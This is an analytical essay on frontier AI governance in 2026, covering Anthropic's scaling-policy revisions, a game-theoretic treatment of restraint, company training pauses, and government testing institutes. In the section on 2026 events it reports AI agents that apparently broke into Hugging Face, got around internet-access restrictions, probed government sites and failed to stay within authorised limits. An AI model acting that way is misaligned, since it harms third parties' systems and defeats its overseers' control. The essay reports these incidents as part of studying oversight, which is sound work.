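A safety policy that a company writes for itself can be more precise than a joint pledge, because it only has to fit that company's models and staff. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund.

### How a policy works

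Anthropic (2026) describes the original idea as "if-then" commitments: if a model reaches a certain level of capability, the company must have certain safeguards in place. The treatment of chemical and biological weapons in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows the steps:

1. The capability threshold is the ability to give significant help to people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, who want to make and use these weapons.
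2. Anthropic's staff, sometimes with outside experts, test whether a model has reached the threshold.
3. The required safeguards, known as ASL-3 protections, include automated filters that block dangerous questions and answers, and security measures against theft of the model weights.
4. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is good enough to go ahead.
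5. The chief executive and the officer also propose amendments. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

The board can block changes to the policy, but it is part of the company that the policy restricts. Anthropic has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may not learn that a safeguard has become optional until that day.

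Testing turned out to be harder than Anthropic expected. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low. But a model that passes may still be little help to someone trying to build a weapon. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available before they end.

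When in doubt, Anthropic has applied the stricter safeguards, as it did when it activated the ASL-3 protections in May 2025. It could be cautious because the filters and security measures were manageable. Caution would be much harder if the company had to stop work until the required safeguard existed.

### From a promise to pause to a promise to report

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy implied that the company would stop in that situation. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) calls itself "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risks acceptable.

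The commitment always had an exception. Williams and Freund explain that under version 1.0, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 allowed this if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or soon would, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also press the American government to act.

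| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | First version, with safety levels and the pause commitment |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Wider exception for careless rivals; tests every six months instead of three; fewer fixed testing methods |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | Two separate thresholds for AI that does AI research; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
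| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | No pause commitment; new Risk Reports and Frontier Safety Roadmap |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Clearer threshold for AI research; a statement that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | The Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel weapons |
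| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Another revision of the AI research threshold; at least 200 employees, instead of all regular-clearance staff, see unredacted reports |

Some of these amendments kept a duty while making it easier to meet. In its log of changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests under version 1.0 three days late and left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Version 2.0 then doubled the three-month interval between tests. Anthropic said the shorter cycle had produced rushed work, which is plausible, but the company was also relaxing a deadline it had just missed. Version 3.2, by contrast, tightened the policy by giving the Trust a power that executives had held.

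Besides removing the pause, version 3.0 dropped the lower of the two thresholds for AI research and kept only the higher one. Reaching the lower threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not reached that threshold, but that ruling this out was increasingly difficult. Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 when it dropped the threshold, so the public still got much of the analysis that the threshold would have required.

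Anthropic has replaced its old commitments with two lists. One contains the safeguards it will maintain whatever its rivals do, including the ASL-3 protections. The other contains recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. Security strong enough to stop government hackers has moved to the second list.

Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it has to explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks. If a decision to proceed depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models create the danger anyway, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals that Anthropic calls "not hard commitments".

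Anthropic has kept up these new practices so far. It published an initial Risk Report in February and another, *Risk Report* (2026), in August. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), by October the company had also built an automated system for finding ways around its filters, nearly three months before its target date. But Anthropic set this goal itself and was the judge of whether it had met it.

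### Anthropic's reasons and the replies

Anthropic's central argument is that the danger to society depends on every frontier developer. If Anthropic stopped while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the newest models. Anthropic acknowledged in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that this situation had not yet arisen, which means it gave up its promise to stop before it had to keep it.

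Anthropic thought three developments had made its old policy hard to defend. Its test results were too ambiguous to make a strong case for asking others to act. The US government had shifted its focus from safety rules to competitiveness. Some of the safeguards planned for later models might be impossible for one company to build alone. Anthropic cites a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

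Williams and Freund report another reason. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could force a pause. This is a real defect, but removing the consequence is only one way to fix it. Another is to keep the consequence and have an outside body decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, so that the decision isn't made by the company that might have to pause.

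Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first. They worried that Anthropic would be more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that companies which had copied the old policy would copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. They also thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals. They later accepted the change, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely and prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

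Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, included the abandoned commitment in a list of Anthropic's failings in October 2026. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, replied by listing sacrifices the company had made, including supporting California's law and delaying its Mythos model. Those choices are evidence about the company's character, but they don't replace the abandoned commitment, because nobody could have predicted them by reading the policy.

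### What companies may do when rivals are less careful

Anthropic made its remaining promises to delay depend on its competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost or contribute to a doubling of the pace of AI progress. An appendix covers three situations:

- If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
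- If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.
- If one competitor introduces a clearly better safeguard at a similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The appendix contains no promise to delay when several developers are close together and at least one is careless, which is the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for rewriting the policy. The second promise can also easily fail to apply, because it requires all competitors to have strong safeguards. If Anthropic had four competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of having strong safeguards, the chance that all four did would be only 41% (0.8⁴), and Anthropic would still need strong evidence of it.

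OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar clauses in 2025. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer released a comparably dangerous system without such safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind's February 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* said more loosely that the company's adoption of the measures might depend on whether others across the field adopted similar ones.

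OpenAI's conditions would make a retreat visible, which Google DeepMind's wording would not. But if a rival's standard were very low, a company could satisfy the comparison by staying only slightly above it. If several developers did this in turn, the least careful one would lower the standards of all the others. These clauses may have changed since August 2026, when Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI planned a rewrite.

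### The argument from competition

The case against relying on company policies has three premises: restraint hurts the developer that practises it, its rivals gain from that restraint, and nobody can force the rivals to hold back as well. If all three are true, a company that makes a promise on its own will break it once keeping it seriously harms its business.

The reasoning can be made precise with a simple game in which two developers each choose whether to hold, meaning wait until their safeguards are ready, or to race. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better. The first number in each pair is the first developer's.

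| First developer | Second developer | Game A: a lone lead is worth most | Game B: joint restraint is worth most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | Holds | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Races | Holds | 4, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Holds | Races | 1, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Races | Races | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

In game A, racing is better whatever the rival does. A developer that races gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races. Both developers therefore race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held.

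An expected penalty above 1 for racing reverses this. With an expected penalty of 1.5, a company that races gets 2.5 if its rival holds and 0.5 if its rival races, so holding is always better. If a regulator catches only one breach in four, the fine has to exceed 4 for the expected penalty to exceed 1.

Repeated play can also support restraint without a regulator. Suppose each developer holds until the other races, and then races forever. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. Holding forever is worth 3/(1 − δ). Racing now is worth 4, followed by 2 in every later round, or 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Holding is at least as good when

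3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ ½.

A developer that expects that whichever company builds a self-improving AI first will stay ahead permanently will put little value on later rounds, so its discount factor δ may be well below one half. Secrecy raises the required discount factor. If the rival needs two rounds to notice the breach instead of one, the racer receives the payoff of 4 twice, and the required discount factor rises to about 0.71.

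A small change in the payoffs gives game B a different result. A developer still does best by racing if its rival races, but if its rival holds, it now does best by holding, which gives it 4 instead of 3. A promise to hold if the other side does is therefore enough, as long as each side can see what the other does. In game A the same promise would be useless without enforcement, because each developer would gain by breaking it if the other kept it. Even in game B, a developer that cannot observe its rival should hold only if it thinks the rival is at least 50% likely to hold.

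The two largest American developers took public positions on this in June 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic backed a pause only if several leading companies in several countries stopped under the same conditions. Anthropic conceded that stopping alone would mostly give the lead to whoever continued, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. OpenAI replied that democratic governments should make the rules and that no single company should decide the pace, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Anthropic's offer fits game B, while OpenAI in effect asked for the outside penalty that would solve game A.

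Neither statement reveals the real payoffs, because a developer in game A also benefits from persuading its rivals to hold and would have the same reason to praise joint restraint. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubts that Anthropic's call was genuine and thinks Amodei wants to go full speed ahead.

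### What happened in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work in the second half of 2026. On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached Critical, the highest level in its framework, for cyberattacks. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026).

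Eleven days later OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) it was using to prepare its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The company had learned in July that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

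In September, after another agent got around restrictions on internet access, OpenAI stopped other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate software tools. AP reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) that the company would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

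Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had suspended its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks and halted outside cyber evaluations. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. It had also stopped the general release of new frontier models. He said no safety incident had caused the training delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

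These decisions support the premise that restraint hurts a company, but the harm seems to have been limited. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei is quoted calling a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He had earlier estimated that holding back Mythos from February to June probably lost Anthropic much of a several-month lead, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Yet Anthropic released other models in September and November, and OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, about seven weeks after news of the shelved release. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of Amodei's announcement, although index funds were also buying the stock that day.

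There is less evidence that rivals gained. Freedom Bunker, a site hostile to Amodei's proposals, reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and November 18. Google was not waiting for other companies, but the releases don't show that it took customers from OpenAI or Anthropic, or that it would have released fewer models if those companies had not held back. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic were both holding back some training at about the same time, so neither had much chance to gain on the other.

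Governments bound a developer at least once, through the June export controls on Anthropic, but those controls lasted only weeks and did not apply to its rivals. Neither export controls nor California's penalties can force all frontier developers to pause. The third premise therefore held for most of 2026.

The August and September pauses are still a poor test of whether promises survive competition. OpenAI had its own reasons to stop after its agents broke into another company's systems, since a second intrusion could have hurt it more than losing two weeks of training. In terms of the game, the incidents lowered the payoff from racing, so the pauses don't show what a company would do when continuing is profitable.

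### Pacing the frontier

On September 12, Amodei proposed a way out of the competition problem in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that developers must slow the growth of their models' abilities so that safety work can catch up. His plan had three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside examiners working inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace, and the United States would seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls.

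Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals. ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. In October Anthropic agreed to an assessment by METR, and in November METR published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Evaluators cannot penalise anyone, but they could quickly tell outsiders whether a developer is holding. That would help a conditional promise work in game B and shorten the delay before retaliation in repeated play.

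In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a complete pause, because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. He asks Congress for risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and rules that tie gains in capability to gains in safety. Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, and an agency could extend the wait. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he also concedes that self-regulation is not enough, since one company that fails to comply could endanger the public.

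Amodei does think competition can reward caution. Anthropic asks new employees who chose it for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and Amodei claims that those companies then become more interested in the practice. If he is right, restraint is not always a competitive disadvantage, because some forms of it attract staff. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the tactic but objects that Anthropic is also encouraging others to race towards superintelligence. Companies may attract staff with a better test or report, but there is no evidence yet that this advantage could make up for a long pause.

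Anthropic's own policy is to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. The mathematician Olle Häggström considers this wait far too short. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) assumes for the sake of argument that self-improving AI would need six more generations of Claude to reach a dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days, compared with 360 to 540 days under the waits of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants from Congress.

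Tech Trenches raises a different objection, that outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see training begin. The delay does have some independent support. Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in its October 26 filing for its stock market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. But Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough to continue and which research counts as safety work during the 14 days.

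### Commitment or case-by-case judgement

A commitment goes beyond a good decision by settling in advance what will trigger an action and what has to happen before the action ends. Among the summer pauses, OpenAI's decision of August 7 comes closest to this. Its 2025 framework required it to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it tightened its controls once it could no longer rule that level out. OpenAI formally placed Astra at the Critical level on September 1 and began releasing the model two days later, with advanced cyber requests blocked. The threshold affected OpenAI's actions, but the company itself judged when it had done enough.

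Anthropic's main threshold had less visible effect. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news digest written with AI, reports that by November 10 Anthropic had changed its stock market filing from saying that it might soon meet its own threshold for greatly accelerated AI research to saying that it "has" met it. The digest also cites the Financial Times for the news that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. If the account is right, Anthropic had reached the level at which its promises about competitors begin to matter. Under version 3.4, reaching that level does not by itself require a pause, and an outside review is required only if the public Risk Report leaves out important information.

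Yet Anthropic did slow down that month. Its policy did not require the measures it took, and Amodei presented them as experiments rather than permanent commitments. The 2026 record therefore fits case-by-case judgement better than durable commitment. The argument from competition explains why Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, but it gave no reason to expect that Anthropic would later delay a model voluntarily.

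The 14-day wait could become a commitment, since it has a clear trigger and a fixed length. For that to happen, Anthropic would have to observe it for several models in a row, including one finished just as a rival was about to take the lead, and let an embedded evaluator confirm each wait.

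## Government testing institutes

A developer that tests its own models also decides whether the results are good enough. A testing institute gives the government a second opinion. The developer lets the institute use a model, often before release. The institute's staff then try to get dangerous help from the model or get around its safeguards, and they tell the developer what they find so it can fix the weaknesses. They also brief officials and sometimes publish their results.

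This work produced DualChem, a chemistry test that Scale AI built with the American institute. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, it has 600 questions on tasks that could serve a good or a harmful purpose. Scale gave the test to about 30 frontier models, which were right about half the time on average. The best were right about two-thirds of the time. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use. Scale keeps the questions secret because models tend to learn the answers to widely shared tests.

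A government testing institute needs skilled staff, annual funding, access to developers' models and a minister who wants to hear the results, but it can lose any of these and still formally exist.

### The American institute from 2023 to 2026

The Commerce Department set up the U.S. AI Safety Institute within NIST in late 2023, around the time of Biden's executive order on AI. The order gave NIST much of its early work on testing guidelines, but it did not create the institute, so the institute stayed open when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

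The new administration changed the institute's purpose before renaming it. In March 2025, a new agreement for members of the institute's research consortium left out AI safety and fairness and included work on reducing "ideological bias". In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI. He told it to concentrate on national security, assess foreign models and resist foreign rules he considered burdensome for American companies.

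Much of the technical work continued. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cites two people familiar with the institute who said it was still testing frontier models and doing research as it had under Biden. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, was still the institute's head of AI safety.

| Function | Under Biden | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models before release | Voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Continues, with renegotiated terms and more developers |
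| Building tests and supporting voluntary standards | A main task | Continues |
| Purpose of the testing | Safety in a broad sense | Changed: mainly national security and American competitiveness |
| Assessing foreign models | A minor task | Changed: a stated priority |
| Leadership | A director of its own | Changed: the head of NIST is acting director |
| Research on AI fairness | Part of the consortium's work | Ended in 2025 |
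| Publishing assessments of models | The institute published several | Ended in June 2026 |

The worst losses came more than a year after the change of president. In April 2026, the White House removed the institute's new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had worked. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Between the two departures, the Commerce Department removed details of the testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft from its website, and the administration stopped the institute from publishing its assessments of models. In August, members of Congress began asking about the unpublished assessments, according to AP.

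The institute also had little say in the government's biggest decision about a frontier model that year. It appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June export controls took the model offline, and officials reportedly briefed Fall on what the model could do. But nobody was required to consider the institute's findings, and Transformer describes the decision as the result of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

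In October, the administration was planning to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relayed a report by The Information. They would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary. Critics told AP that the White House might change or mute findings to please the technology industry, while others thought the institute might gain prominence and money. Both could happen, because the president can more easily hear and control an institute that is closer to him.

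The institute now also competes for the president's attention with the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created in October. The group has 120 days to recommend a federal response to AI, including on standards and how companies report breaches. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* notes that the administration could extend the group's work or transfer it elsewhere.

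### The June 2026 order on reviewing models

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary review of models before release. It followed the appearance of Anthropic's Mythos, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit software flaws, and it covers only cyber capabilities. The review works as follows:

1. A developer chooses to submit a model for evaluation.
2. Agencies test it against a classified benchmark. The National Security Agency, which handles signals intelligence, sets the threshold.
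3. If the model meets the threshold, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose together which partners get early access.

The order rules out using it as a basis for compulsory licensing or approval. An early unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, and a later draft allowed 90 days for it. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) reported that David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, called the cut to 30 days a "game changer" because companies could complete the review alongside their other preparations. The shorter period makes it easier for companies to take part but leaves less time to fix anything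 serious, and the order itself gives no agency the power to stop a release.

The testing institute is not in charge of any of this. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, the Treasury and the departments responsible for defence and homeland security design the review. They only have to consult the commerce secretary, who acts through NIST. Mondaq notes that the order has no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, told The Register that an administration could use this power against companies it dislikes.

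The law firm Skadden thinks the arrangement could become a foundation for more substantial oversight (*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026)). Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it does. The administration completed the detailed rules in August but had not published them by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

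### Money and the bill to make the institute permanent

Transformer puts the American institute's funding at about $15 million this year. Congress appropriated $10 million, and the other $5 million is half of a two-year government loan. The Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million. But the draft would also preempt many state AI laws, so most Democrats do not support it.

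An authorisation lets Congress provide up to a certain amount, but Congress must still vote for the money each year in an appropriations bill. Even if the full $100 million had been authorised, a later Congress could have provided less.

Obernolte also sponsored a narrower bill, H.R. 9363, to establish the institute by statute. The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), in the text dated June 16, contains both of the provisions most often reported. It authorises $20 million for each fiscal year from 2027 to 2032, and the whole section expires five years after enactment. The expiry date is a sunset clause, so the institute's supporters would have to win another vote to keep its legal basis. The text also sets these terms:

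- The institute stays inside NIST, and agreements with developers stay voluntary.
- The director has no power to make or enforce rules.
- The director may publish evaluations but does not have to.
- No government may use information from a developer to regulate the related activity.
- The White House must include the director in any meeting of agencies that it convenes on AI policy.
- The commerce secretary may hire up to 15 technical experts on special pay.

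The committee approved the bill unanimously on June 25, a week after its introduction. Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to provide $100 million a year, but withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. According to Transformer, a House rule prevented the committee from going above $20 million. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more money but did not want to endanger the bill.

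In mid-November, the American Institute of Physics listed no further action on the bill (AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026)). The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Tucson science research funder sees hope for better federal support*. Obernolte is a Republican, but the bill has two Democratic co-sponsors, so the next Congress could pass a similar one.

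### Britain's AI Security Institute

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the British institute in November 2023 at a summit at Bletchley Park. The idea came from his meeting that year with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who told him that AI was improving faster than they had expected (The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026)). The institute has survived the change from a Conservative to a Labour government in July 2024 and a change of Labour prime minister in July 2026, when Andy Burnham took office.

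Britain changed its institute's mission without a change of government. In February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security". The institute would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. The new remit still covered some of the old safety concerns. Kyle told Parliament in *Letter AI Security Institute* that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

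The British institute has much more funding than the American one. Transformer reports almost six times the American funding and more than three times the staff, while AP, which leaves out the loan, calculates about eight times the funding. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year. In October 2026, the British government promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. This addition alone is worth more in dollars than the total of $120 million that H.R. 9363 would authorise over six years.

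The British institute also appears to have more influence than the American one. Transformer points out that the safety information OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published for Mythos and Fable lists several vulnerabilities that the British testers found and none that the American institute found. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, advised Prime Minister Keir Starmer on AI. Under Burnham, she became the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to the government's AI taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

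In late November 2026, the institute's directors warned Burnham that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. Burnham cited their letter before a parliamentary committee and called for an international agreement (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). He also created a cabinet committee on AI with himself as chair. The letter became public because Burnham asked the directors to publish it (10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*). A prime minister who disliked their conclusions could have kept it private.

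The institute has no statute of its own. The website that published de Zoete and Burnikell's warning, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), describes the institute as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Kyle said in November 2024 that he would give the institute more independence and make developers' testing agreements legally binding. Labour had also promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, but Ritchie was still asking the government to deliver them in August 2026, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*.

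The British institute's weak point was its access to models. In September 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Testing resumed in October, when Muncaster's (2026) *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that the Trump administration had blocked access for testers outside the United States. The British government obtained access by working with developers and American officials, and did not announce any new power to demand it. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, told ITPro in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the government's October measures placed no obligation on AI developers.

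### The international network and Australia

Ten governments and the European Union agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to cooperate on AI safety science, and the institutes' international network first met in San Francisco that November. Its ten members include Britain, Canada, the European Union, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and the United States. The members compare testing methods and have run joint tests, for example to see whether a model's safeguards work equally well in different languages. In December 2025, the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

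The network has no power over its members or over developers. Its members can agree on how to run a test, but in 2026 one member's government still cut off another member's testers. Membership is also weak evidence of testing capacity. Australia was a founding member but did not announce its own institute until November 2025, with A$29.9 million in funding. The institute advises existing regulators and has no enforcement powers, though Australia now plans a regulator as well.

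### Does usefulness protect an institute better than a statute?

The argument for relying on an institute's usefulness to preserve it is that every government needs to know what frontier models can do, whatever it thinks of regulation. A new government will therefore keep an institute whose staff can find this out, even if it abolishes the surrounding policies. The American and British institutes both survived without statutes. AP reports that OpenAI, itself a developer, asked policymakers to give the American institute more money and support.

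However, three changes of leader without a closure are weak evidence that the institutes will last. If each change carried a 30% chance of closing the institute affected, there would still be a 34% chance (0.7³) that both institutes survived. They may also have survived for reasons other than their usefulness, since opponents gain little by closing an institute that costs $10 million a year and cannot penalise anyone.

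How useful an institute is also depends on what the government wants. The Trump administration wanted security tests and assessments of foreign models, so the American institute kept the work that served those aims. Its published assessments were useful to the public, but the administration could stop publishing them and still have the information. An institute that survives by being useful to ministers will tend to change to suit them, which protects its staff and their skills better than its original mission.

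A statute can make an institute harder to close. Lewis found that American agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as other agencies. Transformer argues that H.R. 9363 would give the institute stability, which might help it attract talent. But most of what went wrong in 2026 would have been legal under the bill's June text. The text does not protect the director from dismissal, so the White House could still have removed Burns. It makes publication optional, so an administration could still have pressed the director to keep assessments private. The clause on White House meetings would have included Fall in any formal discussion of the June export controls, but the informal lobbying that decided them could still have happened without him.

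South Korea is a possible comparison because its AI Basic Act provides for a safety institute. The act took effect only in January 2026 and has not yet been through a change of government.

The record so far supports the claim about usefulness only for institutes' formal survival. Their independence depends less on whether they rely on usefulness or a statute than on what the statute contains. A duty to publish and a fixed term for the director would address the two clearest American losses, and a legal duty on developers to provide their models would address Britain's loss of access. But published test results can help attackers, so the duty to publish would need an exception for dangerous details. Developers may also share less with an institute that can compel them than with one they trust.

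## Private standards bodies and independent auditors

Ministers can silence a government testing institute or cut its budget. They have less power over a private auditor, but the auditor may rely on the company it examines. Its independence depends on who pays it, who appoints it or its leaders, who gives it access to models and records, and who can impose consequences when it finds a fault.

The White House accord's signatories agreed to hire external auditors, Reuters reported, but these auditors do badly on all four. Each company chooses and pays its own auditor and decides what the auditor may see, and a committee of the company's board decides what to do about the findings. A company could give its auditor more freedom in the contract, but none of the accord's four layers requires it to.

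The best-known problem is that auditors may depend on money from the industry they audit. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare industry-funded AI evaluation with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks selling bonds paid agencies to rate those bonds, so an agency that gave low ratings risked losing customers.

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, showed how much the rules on appointing and paying auditors can matter. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For about half of 473 factories, Esther Duflo and three other economists assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and remeasured some of the pollution. In the second year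 they also paid more for accurate reports. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the economists changed several rules together, they couldn't tell which change mattered most. AI evaluations also involve more judgement than pollution readings, so they are harder to check by repeating them.

Even an independently funded auditor can examine only what the company lets it see. According to Nguyen and colleagues, AI companies now grant access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and for one release at a time. An evaluator that writes a harsh report may not get access to the next model.

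Most auditors cannot punish anyone either. They can refuse to issue a certificate, but that hurts a company only if a customer, insurer, court or regulator wants to see one.

### How a formal standard is made

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in December 2023. Their members are national standards bodies, which make a standard in roughly these steps:

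1. A member proposes the standard, and the members of the relevant committee vote on whether to start work.
2. Experts nominated by the members write a draft.
3. The committee's members comment, and the experts revise the draft until there is broad agreement.
4. The members vote on the result. It passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members approve and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
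5. ISO and IEC publish the standard, sometimes after a further vote. At least every five years, the members decide whether to keep, revise or withdraw it.

The process usually takes about three years because the committee tries to settle objections instead of outvoting the people who make them.

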